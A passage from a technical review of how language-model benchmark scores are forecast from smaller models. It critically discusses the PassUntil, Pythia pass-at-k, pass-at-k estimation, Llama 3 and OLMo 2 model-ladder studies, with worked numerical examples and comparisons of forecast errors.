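The formula has the same form as OpenAI's but differs in two ways. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, while Hu and colleagues average the pass rates first and then take the logarithm. They therefore forecast the ordinary benchmark score, and individual pass rates of zero cause no problem. They also put parameters instead of compute on the horizontal axis. Because they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, compute rises with the square of the parameter count, and an exponent of 0.29 in parameters corresponds to about 0.145 in compute.

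The law assumes one dominant answer, which is plainly false for programming, so it needs checking against data. Hu and colleagues trained two families of seven models, from 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on code mixed with general text. On HumanEval, the fitted line for the code-only family has $c = 3.54$ and $\alpha = 0.29$, with $N$ in billions. It gives a pass rate of about 0.009% for the smallest model and 4.4% for the one with 1.5 billion parameters. They report a strongly linear relationship on all three of their forecasting tasks, HumanEval, Emoji Movie and Date Understanding (a BIG-Bench task of short puzzles about calendar dates).

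### Fitting a benchmark, a question and a loss

The simplest forecast, the dataset-level fit, averages the pass rate over all questions for each small model and draws one line through the results. Its weakness is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. The two HumanEval problems whose pass rates the team published show how far apart they can be:

| Parameters | 0.03B | 0.1B | 0.2B | 0.5B | 0.9B | 1.5B |
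|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 24 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 35% | 36% | 57% | 80% |
| Problem 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

The average of the two pass rates comes almost entirely from problem 24, which has little room left to improve, so it doesn't show how fast problem 20 is still improving. A line through the endpoints gives an exponent of about 0.85 for problem 24, and a line through problem 20's nonzero results gives about 0.38. Extending these lines to 2.45 billion parameters gives predicted pass rates of about 86% for problem 24 and 1.8% for problem 20.

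The instance-level fit draws a separate line for each question and averages the forecasts. It breaks down on the hardest questions, where the small models have too few successes to fit a line. OpenAI had dropped its 15 hardest problems for that reason. Hu and colleagues kept theirs, and used the loss on the reference answer to fill the gap:

1. On the easier questions, where they have both a pass rate and a loss $L$ (summed over all the tokens of the reference answer), they fit a ratio between $-\log PU$ and $L$.
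2. For each question, they extend the trend in loss from the smaller models to the 2.4-billion-parameter one.
3. They convert the predicted loss into a predicted pass rate with the fitted ratio.

If a model could pass only by reproducing the reference answer token by token, the ratio of $-\log PU$ to $L$ would be 1. On Date Understanding it was 0.96. On HumanEval it was 0.22 for one family and 0.23 for the other, because many other programs also pass. If a reference program has a summed loss of 50, the model's chance of writing exactly that program is about 2 in $10^{22}$, but a ratio of 0.22 implies a pass rate of about 1 in 60,000.

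The method takes both steps in Wei's challenge, using small models' measured pass rates to convert loss to score. But it estimates the conversion ratio from questions that small models sometimes solve and applies it to questions they don't solve. Among questions with the same loss, the unsolved ones probably have lower pass rates, so the converted forecasts are likely to be somewhat too high.

### The forecasts against the results

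The team used the six models up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the seventh. The relative errors follow from the published pass rates:

| Test | Training data | Actual pass rate | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Instance-level forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9.3% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21.3% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
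| Date Understanding | code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9.0% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | −8.7% | 0.311% | +19.3% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the smallest of eight forecast errors, and such close agreement must be partly luck. Even with 1,600 attempts at each of the 164 problems, chance alone would give the measured pass rate a standard error of up to 0.8% of its value, about 15 times the reported error. Over the four tests, the instance-level method has an average error of 6%, compared with 12% for the dataset-level method, though it made the Emoji Movie forecast worse. All eight errors are below a tenth of an order of magnitude.

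A forecast should also be more accurate than assuming that scores stay the same as the model grows. The fitted dataset-level lines put the 1.5-billion-parameter models at about 4.4%, 3.3%, 0.23% and 0.16% on the four tests, in the table's order. Those scores would have been 26%, 23%, 33% and 39% too low as predictions for the larger model. Most of the forecasts are clearly better than that, but the dataset-level forecast for HumanEval in the code-and-text family, which was 21% too high, is hardly better.

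In the ICLR abstract, Hu and colleagues say they made the HumanEval prediction "before training starts", which would make it a registered forecast. But they published no dated record, and the paper contains two forecasts for the same test and doesn't identify which one they fixed beforehand. The inputs came only from the smaller models, so they could have made the prediction in advance. Without evidence that they also chose the method in advance, it is safer to count all eight predictions as back-tests.

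### A lead of 2.5

The lead is short. The 1.5-billion-parameter model (1.542 billion, to be exact) trained on 30.8 billion tokens, and the 2.4-billion one (2.45 billion) on 49.0 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes $2.85 \times 10^{20}$ and $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP:

$$\frac{2.45 \times 49.0}{1.542 \times 30.8} \approx 2.5$$

The models in the fit span a factor of about 1,800 in compute, and Hu and colleagues extrapolated beyond them by a factor of only 2.5. OpenAI claimed a factor of 1,000 for its forecast of GPT-4's coding score, and later back-tests on Pythia models also extrapolate much further than 2.5. Hu and colleagues list the scale as a limitation and say they have not yet tried to forecast models of 10 billion parameters or more.

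Forecasting a slightly larger model hardly tests the exponent $\alpha$, on which any longer forecast depends. If the fitted HumanEval curve for the code-only family is held at 4.4% for 1.5 billion parameters and only $\alpha$ changes, the fitted value of 0.29 predicts 6.5% for the 2.4-billion model, while 0.22 predicts 6.0%, which is what the model scored. But the pass rate would reach 50% at about 280 billion parameters with $\alpha = 0.29$ and at about 1.4 trillion with $\alpha = 0.22$. At 20 tokens per parameter, those two estimates differ by a factor of about 27 in compute. So a forecast that was 9% off at a lead of 2.5 could be off by more than an order of magnitude in the compute needed for the ability to become useful.

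The study forecast a rise on the flat part of the curve, not a jump. The pass rates run from about 0.3% to 6%, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model was still failing at least 94% of the time. A normal test would usually have missed the rise on Emoji Movie, one of the best-known threshold abilities in BIG-Bench. With one attempt at each of its 41 questions, the largest model would have scored zero about 90% of the time.

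Very low pass rates are also hard to interpret. On Date Understanding the answer is a calendar date, and guessing a random day in the right year would succeed about 0.27% of the time. The largest model's pass rate was 0.35%. The smallest model's was about 0.001%, probably because it couldn't yet keep to the right format or the right year. The steady increase between them may mostly reflect models learning to reply with a plausible date, as small models in other studies learned to reply with a valid option before they learned the right one.

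### Questions taken out of the tests

Hu and colleagues removed questions that need something different from the rest of the test, which they call distracting factors. They dropped nine of the 50 sampled Emoji Movie questions because the film titles are also ordinary words, such as *It*, *Big* and *Soul*. The grader accepts any output that contains the title, so a long enough output will include these words by accident. Pass rates on these questions were about the same for small and large models. The team also dropped three of 50 Date Understanding questions because a model can answer them by copying. In one, a meeting has moved to "tomorrow, 10/16/1924" and the model is asked for tomorrow's date.

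A few questions can strongly affect an average this low. If a model copied the correct answer to one question in 50 on 30% of its attempts, those copied answers alone would add 0.6 percentage points to the average, more than the entire pass rate in the final test. Leaving such questions in would have produced a flatter, less predictable curve that mostly measured copying.

The team argues that it chose which questions to remove by reading them, so the choice leaked nothing about the largest model. This is convincing for Emoji Movie, where the team used a standard list of common words, which also removed *Inception* and *Interstellar*. Removing the date questions was a judgment call, and a forecaster with a new benchmark would have to make similar calls without knowing which questions will distort the curve. The published forecasts are for the trimmed tests, while users usually see a score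 on the full one. OpenAI grouped HumanEval problems by difficulty, which kept the easy ones in the test but stopped them from swamping the hard ones.

### Tasks on which progress accelerated

The misses came from a different part of BIG-Bench, a set of eight tasks called unnatural in-context learning. Each prompt shows four examples of an odd rule, and the model has to apply it to a new case. In one task, 2015-10-22 becomes !10!22!2015!. In another, the minus sign means plus, so the answer to "10 - 10 =" is 20. The team used 20 questions per task, counted only exact answers and allowed up to 100,000 attempts.

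The PassUntil paper sorts curves by the shape of $F(N) = \log(-\log PU)$ plotted against $\log N$. A straight line is ordinary scaling law growth. If $F$ is convex, progress is slower than the scaling law predicts, which the paper calls sub-scaling growth. If $F$ is concave, progress is faster, which it calls super-scaling growth or "accelerated emergence". All three look much alike on an ordinary graph of the pass rate, because the rate rises slowly and then quickly in each case. A forecaster who fits a straight line to $F$ will be roughly right about scaling law growth, too optimistic about sub-scaling growth and too pessimistic about accelerated emergence.

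In the main text, Hu and colleagues say that five of the eight tasks had strictly concave curves, and that the other three lacked one or two data points because the smallest models never succeeded. The appendix gives a less tidy picture. One of the five concave curves belongs to the arithmetic task with the redefined minus sign, where the team noticed an inverse scaling trend. Its curve bends the right way, but it isn't an example of an ability arriving early. Among the other three tasks, one showed slightly slowing progress. Putting the two accounts together gives:

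| Tasks | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting dates in a strange form and back, copying a list, reversing a word | 4 | progress accelerated |
| Arithmetic with a redefined minus sign | 1 | concave curve, but scores tended to fall with size |
| Restoring a reversed word | 1 | progress slowed slightly; the smallest model scored zero |
| Rearranging strings of digits laid out like dates | 2 | the two smallest models scored zero after 100,000 attempts per question |

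Pass rates on some of the four accelerating tasks appear to have climbed most of the way to 100% within the range of model sizes tested, while the tasks that followed the law stayed below 6%. The study's only real jumps were therefore on tasks where its formula failed.

Part of the bend could come from the scale of the graph. At high pass rates, $\log(-\log PU)$ is so sensitive that moving from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as moving from 10% to about 79%. A simple skill such as copying a list may saturate quickly and drag the end of the curve down, at a point where users would no longer care about the difference. The team estimated uncertainty by resampling the 20 questions in each task, but 20 questions written to test one skill give a rough curve at best.

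On the two tasks with date-like strings, PassUntil could not have produced a forecast from the 0.03- and 0.1-billion-parameter models alone, because their pass rates were still zero after two million attempts per model on each task. The team left these cases for future work.

### Many steps or several circuits

Hu and colleagues then ask what could bend a curve in this way. The obvious candidate is that the task has many steps, but they prove that, if each step obeys the task scaling law, this produces the opposite bend. With step $i$ succeeding at the rate $\exp(-c_i N^{-\alpha_i})$, the whole task gives

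$$F(N) = \log \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}$$

which is always convex in $\log N$, and straight only if every step improves at the same speed. The easy steps improve first and lift the score quickly. Then the slowest step holds everything back.

As an invented example, take a task with two steps, one with $c = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the other with $c = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The pass rate is 0.005% at one billion parameters and 1.6% at ten billion. A straight line through those points predicts 18% at 100 billion and 50% at a trillion, but the actual rates are 13% and 29%. A forecaster using the line would expect the ability too early, so the error would be a false alarm rather than a surprise.

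This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, whose argument concerned ordinary graphs. If the steps obey the law, taking two logarithms largely undoes the effect of multiplying their success probabilities, so the jump can be forecast. The abstract of the 2023 version goes further and claims that the theorem refutes the multi-step explanation of emergence, but it does so only for steps that are independent and obey the law. If improvement on one step accelerates, improvement on the whole task can too.

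The alternative that Hu and colleagues propose is that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that each carry out their own procedure for the task, and that the task goes as well as the best of them. Then

$$F(N) = \min_i \left(\log c_i - \alpha_i \log N\right)$$

and the minimum of several straight lines is concave. With invented numbers again, let one circuit rely on memorized examples ($c = 5$, $\alpha = 0.1$) and another apply the general rule ($c = 50$, $\alpha = 1$). At one and ten billion parameters the memorizing circuit is better, and the pass rate goes from 0.7% to 1.9%. Extending that trend predicts 4.3% at 100 billion parameters. By then the general circuit has overtaken it, and the actual pass rate is 61%. No amount of sampling at the smaller sizes would have revealed it, because the pass rate there reflects only the circuit that happens to be ahead.

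The idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples starts, after much more training, to get unseen ones right. One account of grokking is that a general circuit becomes more efficient than a memorizing one. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues studied the competition between memorization and generalization on an algorithmic task, varying model size and the amount of training data. Experiments on a controlled task like this can show that such competition is possible, but not that it explains the curves for reformatting dates or copying lists.

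The PassUntil study offers little direct evidence that accelerating performance can be predicted. The team fitted a blend of two circuits to the accelerating tasks, and it followed the points better than a straight line did. This is unsurprising, since the blend has four free constants, the line has two, and each task has at most seven models. Hu and colleagues call their validation superficial and write that they only *fit* the curves for tasks that display emergence, with a long way to go before they can *predict* them. They add that they have not done a thorough set of predictions even for the tasks that follow the law. They also warn that once a model is large enough, a stronger circuit might take over from any trend fitted to early progress, so they call for more research into how models work internally.

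## Pythia: pass rates back-tested across five orders of magnitude of compute

Hu and colleagues forecast across a 2.5-fold gap in compute, which is too small to test the exponent that longer forecasts depend on. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran a back-test on models that span about 100,000-fold in compute. The team includes the three researchers who wrote the 2023 "mirage" paper, which argued that jumps were predictable but did not try to predict one. The models are from 2023, so the results are historical and do not cover current systems.

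### Checkpoints, problems and attempts

Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia because EleutherAI published the models at many stages of training. *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the family, describes 154 public checkpoints for each of 16 models. The team took eight checkpoints per size, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and left out some extremely overtrained ones that earlier research had found to behave abnormally. The forecast target was the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of its training on 300 billion tokens, which used about $2.16 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of GPT-3's compute.

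Because the back-test includes checkpoints, a model with a tenth of the target's compute can be either a smaller model that finished training or the target itself a tenth of the way through training. At short leads, the fit includes the target's own earlier checkpoints, so it partly tests whether a model's late training continues its early training. A developer who has not yet started the large run would not have those checkpoints.

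The tests were 128 random school-level word problems from GSM8K and 128 random competition problems from MATH. Most of the Pythia checkpoints were trained with no more compute than the small models that Du and colleagues found stayed near zero on GSM8K, so the back-test mainly covers the flat part of the curve.

To measure the low pass rates there, the team drew at least 16,384 attempts per problem from every checkpoint, and continued until a problem had 10 successes or 32,768 attempts. Stopping at ten successes inflates the measured rate by about a tenth at most, far less than stopping at one or two, as Hu and colleagues did. Schaeffer and colleagues then converted the counts to pass-at-k, with $k$ as high as 10,000. For a problem with $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate is

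$$\text{pass-at-}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With one success in four attempts and $k=2$, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the measured rate of 25% into $1-(1-p)^2$ gives 44%. That formula is concave in $p$, so noise in the measured rate makes its estimates too low on average.

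At $k = 10{,}000$, a high score on GSM8K may be weak evidence of mathematical ability. The answers are whole numbers, and most are small. A model guessing at random among 1,000 numbers that include the correct answer would almost certainly guess it at least once in 10,000 attempts.

### Three laws for the same pass rates

Schaeffer and colleagues averaged pass-at-k over the 128 problems, took the negative logarithm, and fitted three formulas to the result separately for each value of $k$.

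The compute law adds a constant to the formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding score:

$$-\log(\text{pass-at-}k) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$C$ is training compute, and $E_0$, which the team calls the irreducible error, is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. On GSM8K, $E_0$ is about 2 for a single attempt and falls to about zero by 100 attempts. With natural logarithms, a value of 2 caps the pass rate at $e^{-2}$, or 14%. Later models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so this fitted ceiling is clearly no guide to what larger language models can do, even though those models also differ from Pythia in their data and training. On MATH, $E_0$ is still about 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, a ceiling of 64%.

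The constant $E_0$ matters more as the forecast extends to larger amounts of compute. Suppose that the target's true single-attempt pass rate is 2%, and that the compute law holds exactly with $E_0 = 2$ and the fitted GSM8K exponent of 0.121. Models with a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the target's compute would then have pass rates of 0.04% and 0.48%. A forecaster who fitted the law without the constant to those two points would predict 2.6% for the target, close to the true 2%. For a model with 10,000 times the target's compute, the same fit would give 18%, while the law with the constant gives 7%.

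The exponent $\alpha$ rises with the number of attempts. On GSM8K it goes from 0.121 at one attempt to 0.375 at 10,000, and on MATH it reaches about 0.58 at 10,000. When $E_0$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.375, ten times more compute divides the negative log pass rate by 2.4, which would raise a pass rate of 10% to 38%.

The parameters-and-tokens law splits compute into model size $N$ and training tokens $D$:

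$$-\log(\text{pass-at-}k) = \mathcal{E}_0 + \frac{N_0}{N^{\beta}} + \frac{D_0}{D^{\gamma}}$$

This helps because models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in size and training data. Training Pythia's 14-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens took about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, as did training its 1.4-billion-parameter model on its first 3 billion tokens. The compute law gives them the same pass rate, although the smaller model had too much data for its size and the larger one had too little.

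Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the compute law follows from this one if developers always divide compute between size and data in the best way, with

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

They also derive how much a poor division of compute between model size and training data hurts performance. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.6 (invented values), a model ten times larger than the best size for its compute would only match an ideally balanced model with about 8% of the compute. Pythia's models all train on the same text, so most can't be ideally balanced, and the compute law is at best an approximation for them.

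The second law fit the whole set of checkpoints more closely, but it was comparatively far off on the largest ones. In theory the two laws share the same irreducible error, yet the fitted values for one attempt on GSM8K were about 2 and 3.87, which correspond to pass-rate ceilings of 14% and 2%. The ceilings therefore differ sevenfold, even though both curves fit the same points reasonably well.

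The third law replaces training resources with answer likelihood. Benchmarks such as GSM8K come with a written solution to each problem, and the law relates the pass rate to the probability $G$ that a model assigns to these reference solutions, averaged over the problems:

$$-\log(\text{pass-at-}k) = \xi_0 + K_0\,(-\log G)^{\kappa}$$

The paper's text calls the average a log-likelihood, but its formula averages the probabilities themselves, so a few problems dominate. If a model gives the solution to one problem a probability of $10^{-10}$ and the solution to another $10^{-40}$, the average is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, and improvement on the second problem barely changes it until that problem's probability approaches the first's.

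### Forecasting the largest model from cheaper ones

The back-test repeats one procedure with different amounts of data:

1. Choose a cap on compute, $C_{\max}$, below the target's.
2. Fit the law to all checkpoints at or below the cap.
3. Extend the fitted curve to the target.
4. Compare the forecast with the target's measured result.
5. Raise the cap and repeat.

The lead is the target's compute divided by $C_{\max}$. The error is $|\hat{y} - y|/y$, where $y$ is the target's true value of $-\log(\text{pass-at-}k)$ and $\hat{y}$ is the forecast.

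For each law, the error fell as the fit included more expensive checkpoints and then leveled off. The GSM8K results were:

| Law | Attempts | Longest lead with reliable forecasts | Error after leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 or 100 | about 100 | about 10% |
| Compute | 10,000 | about 30 | below 100% |
| Parameters and tokens | all values tested | about 100 to 300 | comparable; slightly lower for few attempts |
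| Reference likelihood | all values tested | none, if it used the target's own likelihood | comparable; slightly higher for many attempts |

Schaeffer and colleagues judged from plots where forecasts became reliable, so these leads are approximate. A hundredfold lead is a tenth of the one OpenAI claimed for GPT-4's coding score, but it is longer than some others. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026), for example, forecasts accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the training budget.

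A 10% error on this scale is not a 10% error in the pass rate. It turns a true rate $p$ into a forecast of $p^{1.1}$ or $p^{0.9}$, and the effect is largest when successes are rare:

| True pass rate | Forecast if 10% off toward failure | Forecast if 10% off toward success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 47% | 54% |
| 95% | 94.5% | 95.5% |

The paper gives the target's pass rates only in plots, so the rates here are illustrative. Because the error is measured on the logarithm of the pass rate, a 10% error doubles or halves a pass rate of 0.1% but shifts one of 95% by only half a percentage point. The larger error for 10,000 attempts is a small miss in percentage points, because pass rates on GSM8K come close to 100% with that many attempts. Near 100%, the logarithm is close to zero, so even a small miss is a large relative error. If the true rate is 95%,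 an error of 100% means a forecast of 90% or 100%, whereas at a true rate of 60% it would mean a forecast of 36% or 100%.

How much a forecast improves on assuming no change depends on the lead. In the earlier example of a 2% target with $E_0 = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.121$, a model with a hundredth of the target's compute would have a 0.48% pass rate, so assuming no change would give an error of 36% on this scale. For a model with a tenth of the compute, the error would be 16%. A law with a 10% error is therefore well worth using at a lead of 100 but only slightly better than assuming no change at a lead of 10.

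It is odd that the error levels off, because a fit that includes checkpoints close to the target should have only a short way to extrapolate. A shortage of attempts on the target can't explain this for $k=1$, where the team had more than two million attempts at the 128 problems. More likely the curves have slightly the wrong shape, as the parameters-and-tokens law's poor fit to the largest checkpoints suggests.

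The conclusion that forecasts work within about two orders of magnitude rests on a single target model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the compute law's constants fluctuated until the fit included checkpoints within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target, then settled at their values from the fit to all checkpoints. Some of that convergence is automatic, because the last fit in the series contains nearly all the data. It is also impossible to tell from one target whether the constants settled because the checkpoints were close to it or because Pythia models behave more regularly above about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. If the second explanation is right, forecasts made from checkpoints above that level might work well beyond a factor of 100. Repeating the back-test with the 1-billion-parameter model as the target would help distinguish these explanations.

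Using a sample of 128 problems also adds uncertainty. If a model scored 4.7% by always solving six of them and never solving the other 122, the standard error from sampling the problems would be 1.9 percentage points. This doesn't undermine the back-test, which used the same problems for every checkpoint, but it matters for forecasting scores on the full benchmark.

### A likelihood law that needs the finished model

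The reference-likelihood law had the most stable constants. On GSM8K, they were close to their final values even when the fit used only checkpoints with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a robust signal for long-range forecasting.

The law needs the target model's own likelihood on the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues describe no step in which they forecast this likelihood from models trained with less compute, so they appear to have measured it on the trained target. If so, the procedure estimates one score of a finished model from another score of the same model, and it cannot predict the pass rate before training. The five orders of magnitude are then the range of compute over which the conversion holds, not the range over which it can forecast.

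The conversion is still useful because measuring the likelihood takes one pass through each written solution, while measuring the pass rate took at least 16,384 attempts per problem. A developer could fit the law on small models, then apply it to every checkpoint of a large training run to estimate pass rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling.

To turn it into a forecast, a developer would also have to predict the likelihood, as Hu and colleagues did a short way ahead. Any error in that prediction would add to the law's own error. If $\xi_0$ is zero, a 10% error in the forecast of $-\log G$ becomes an error of about $10\kappa$% in $-\log(\text{pass-at-}k)$.

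The likelihood law's stable constants did not produce better forecasts. Even with the target's likelihood apparently supplied, it predicted pass rates about as well as the other two laws, and slightly worse for large $k$. It was also not as stable on MATH, where its exponent $\kappa$ settled only within about two orders of magnitude of the target, while the compute law's $\alpha$ and the size exponent $\beta$ held steady over three orders and the token exponent $\gamma$ over one. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't know why the benchmarks differ, but suggest that the task's difficulty or its distance from the training text may explain it.

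They are also surprised that the law works at all, since the answer key's solution is only one of an enormous number of correct ones. They ask whether the relationship would survive strong optimization pressure. For instance, a model that had memorized the published solutions would assign them high probabilities without necessarily being able to solve similar problems.

### The sampling error of rare successes

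The team was able to draw more attempts per problem than the largest $k$ it studied. Most evaluators can't, and have to estimate pass-at-1,000 from perhaps a hundred attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studies how wrong such estimates can be. It holds the model fixed and extrapolates only the number of attempts, so it measures the quality of the data that would go into a forecast across model sizes.

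They show that one set of attempts supports very different precision at different values of $k$. With $n$ attempts at a problem that has true pass rate $p$, the variance of the measured pass rate is $p(1-p)/n$, while the variance of the estimated pass-at-$n$ is

$$(1-p)^n - (1-p)^{2n}$$

If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem with a 0.1% pass rate, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. The true pass-at-1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds, is 63%. The estimate from these attempts is 100% if any succeeded and 0% otherwise, so its standard error is 48 points. Averaging over 128 such problems reduces the standard error to about 4 points.

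The Pythia data have a milder version of the same problem. If a small checkpoint solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, the team would see no success in 32,768 attempts 72% of the time and would record zero. A single success would give an estimated pass-at-10,000 of about 31%, when the true value is 9.5%. Each such success adds about 0.24 percentage points to the average over 128 problems, a noticeable distortion when that average is small.

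Kazdan and colleagues also prove that, for any problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one value of $k$ determines the estimate at every other. The Pythia study's results for 1, 100 and 10,000 attempts all come from the same set of attempts, so they are not three independent confirmations of a law.

Evaluators usually extrapolate in $k$ by fitting a straight line to the estimates with both axes logarithmic. The fit treats the estimates as independent and equally precise, and the line has no upper limit. If an evaluator measures 20% at 10 attempts and 40% at 80, the line gives 80% at 640 and 160% at 5,120. Kazdan and colleagues found that such lines often predicted pass rates above 100%. An earlier method, which sorted problems into bins by their measured pass rates, consistently underestimated pass rates at large $k$.

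Their alternative assumes that pass rates across a benchmark's problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two adjustable constants. They fit the constants directly to the numbers of successes and attempts, then average $1-(1-p)^k$ over the fitted curve. They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because at large $k$ nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hardest problems.

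They tested this on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering competition mathematics, competitive programming and prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, about 80 per problem, to predict results that could be checked against the full records. The new method was the most accurate on all three, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

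The method can't fully distinguish a rarely solved problem from an impossible one, a difficulty OpenAI also faced with its 15 excluded problems. In a simulation with half the problems easy and half impossible, spreading attempts evenly produced forecasts that were too high, and concentrating them on the unsolved problems corrected this much faster. A beta distribution also implies that every problem can be solved with enough attempts, so the team tried a version that allows some problems to be impossible.

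Even the full records stop at a pass rate of about one in 10,000, which Kazdan and colleagues say places a hard limit on how well they can check their forecasts. They add that the largest developers, whose models answer far more requests, need forecasts for values of $k$ several orders of magnitude higher. The amount of sampling required also limits the Pythia approach, which needed many attempts at every problem from dozens of checkpoints. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues try to reduce this sampling by estimating each model's ability separately from the characteristics of each question, instead of measuring every pair of model and benchmark in isolation.

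## From answer likelihood to benchmark accuracy

On multiple-choice tests, where repeated sampling helps little, forecasters mostly rely on answer likelihood and follow the two steps in Wei's 2023 challenge. They use smaller models to forecast a larger model's loss on the correct answers, then convert that loss into accuracy with a fitted curve. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI have tried this on their own models. Other groups have tested whether forecasting accuracy directly works better, and have studied why both approaches fail on some benchmarks.

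### The loss forecast and the conversion

For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, a typical formula for the loss forecast is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain at any scale. The conversion usually takes an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy of a model with a very high loss, which on most tests is the guessing rate, and $a + b$ is the ceiling. Accuracy is halfway between the two at loss $L_0$. The parameter $k$ sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as the loss falls.

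The effect of a loss error on forecast accuracy depends on where it falls on the curve. In a hypothetical four-option test with $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$, $k = -8$ and $L_0 = 0.9$, a forecast loss of 1.0 gives a forecast accuracy of 48%. If the true loss is 0.9, the actual accuracy is 62.5%. Near the top of the curve, the same error of 0.1, between losses of 0.6 and 0.5, changes accuracy by only about three points.

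Forecasting is harder from the flat end of the curve. Suppose the forecaster has only two models, with losses of 1.5 and 1.3. The curve above gives them accuracies of 25.6% and 27.9%. A second curve, with a ceiling of 55% and its halfway point at a loss of 1.01, gives 25.6% and 27.7%. Even a test as long as MMLU is too short to distinguish the two curves from these models' scores. But at a loss of 0.7, the first curve predicts 87% and the second 53%. To choose between them, the forecaster needs a model already well up the slope or an assumption about the ceiling.

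### Llama 3 405B on ARC-Challenge

Meta used the method to plan its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It first trained small models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP for each. At each level of compute, it fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took the lowest point as the best size for that level. It then fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss of the best-sized models on a benchmark's correct answers, and extended the line to the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP planned for the large model.

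The lead for the loss forecast is therefore 3,800, nearly four times the lead OpenAI claimed for GPT-4's coding score. The lead for the accuracy forecast is shorter, because Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the conversion curve. Those models had more training compute than any of the small ones, so they covered the upper part of the curve. Meta had trained them with a different data mix and tokenizer, so the fit assumes that the same loss means the same accuracy in both families.

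Meta shows the result for one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. It says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score and gives the comparison as a plot, without a number for the error. Meta says the method allows forecasts before training starts, but it published this one together with the result, so it is safer to count it as a back-test. A straight line can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict a negative loss.

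### The OLMo 2 model ladder

A test on OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, covers more benchmarks and includes the prediction errors. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained four models of each size, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.

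At six operations per parameter per token, the largest ladder model used about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The targets used $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ and $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly 80 and 200 times as much. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. This is a back-test because the targets' scores were available for comparison.

The team used eight multiple-choice tests. They measured loss as the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, which reduces the influence of the tokenizer. For each test, they fitted the loss formula to the 16 finished models and the conversion curve to about 1,400 checkpoints saved during training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the fit from breaking down when the small models have barely started to do well.

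The ladder column in the table gives the approximate accuracy of the largest ladder model, estimated from the published spread of its last ten checkpoints. This estimate could be off by two or three points.

| Test | Ladder | 7B forecast | 7B result | 13B forecast | 13B result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36% | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 64% | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
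| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 52% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 64% | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 38% | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 70% | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
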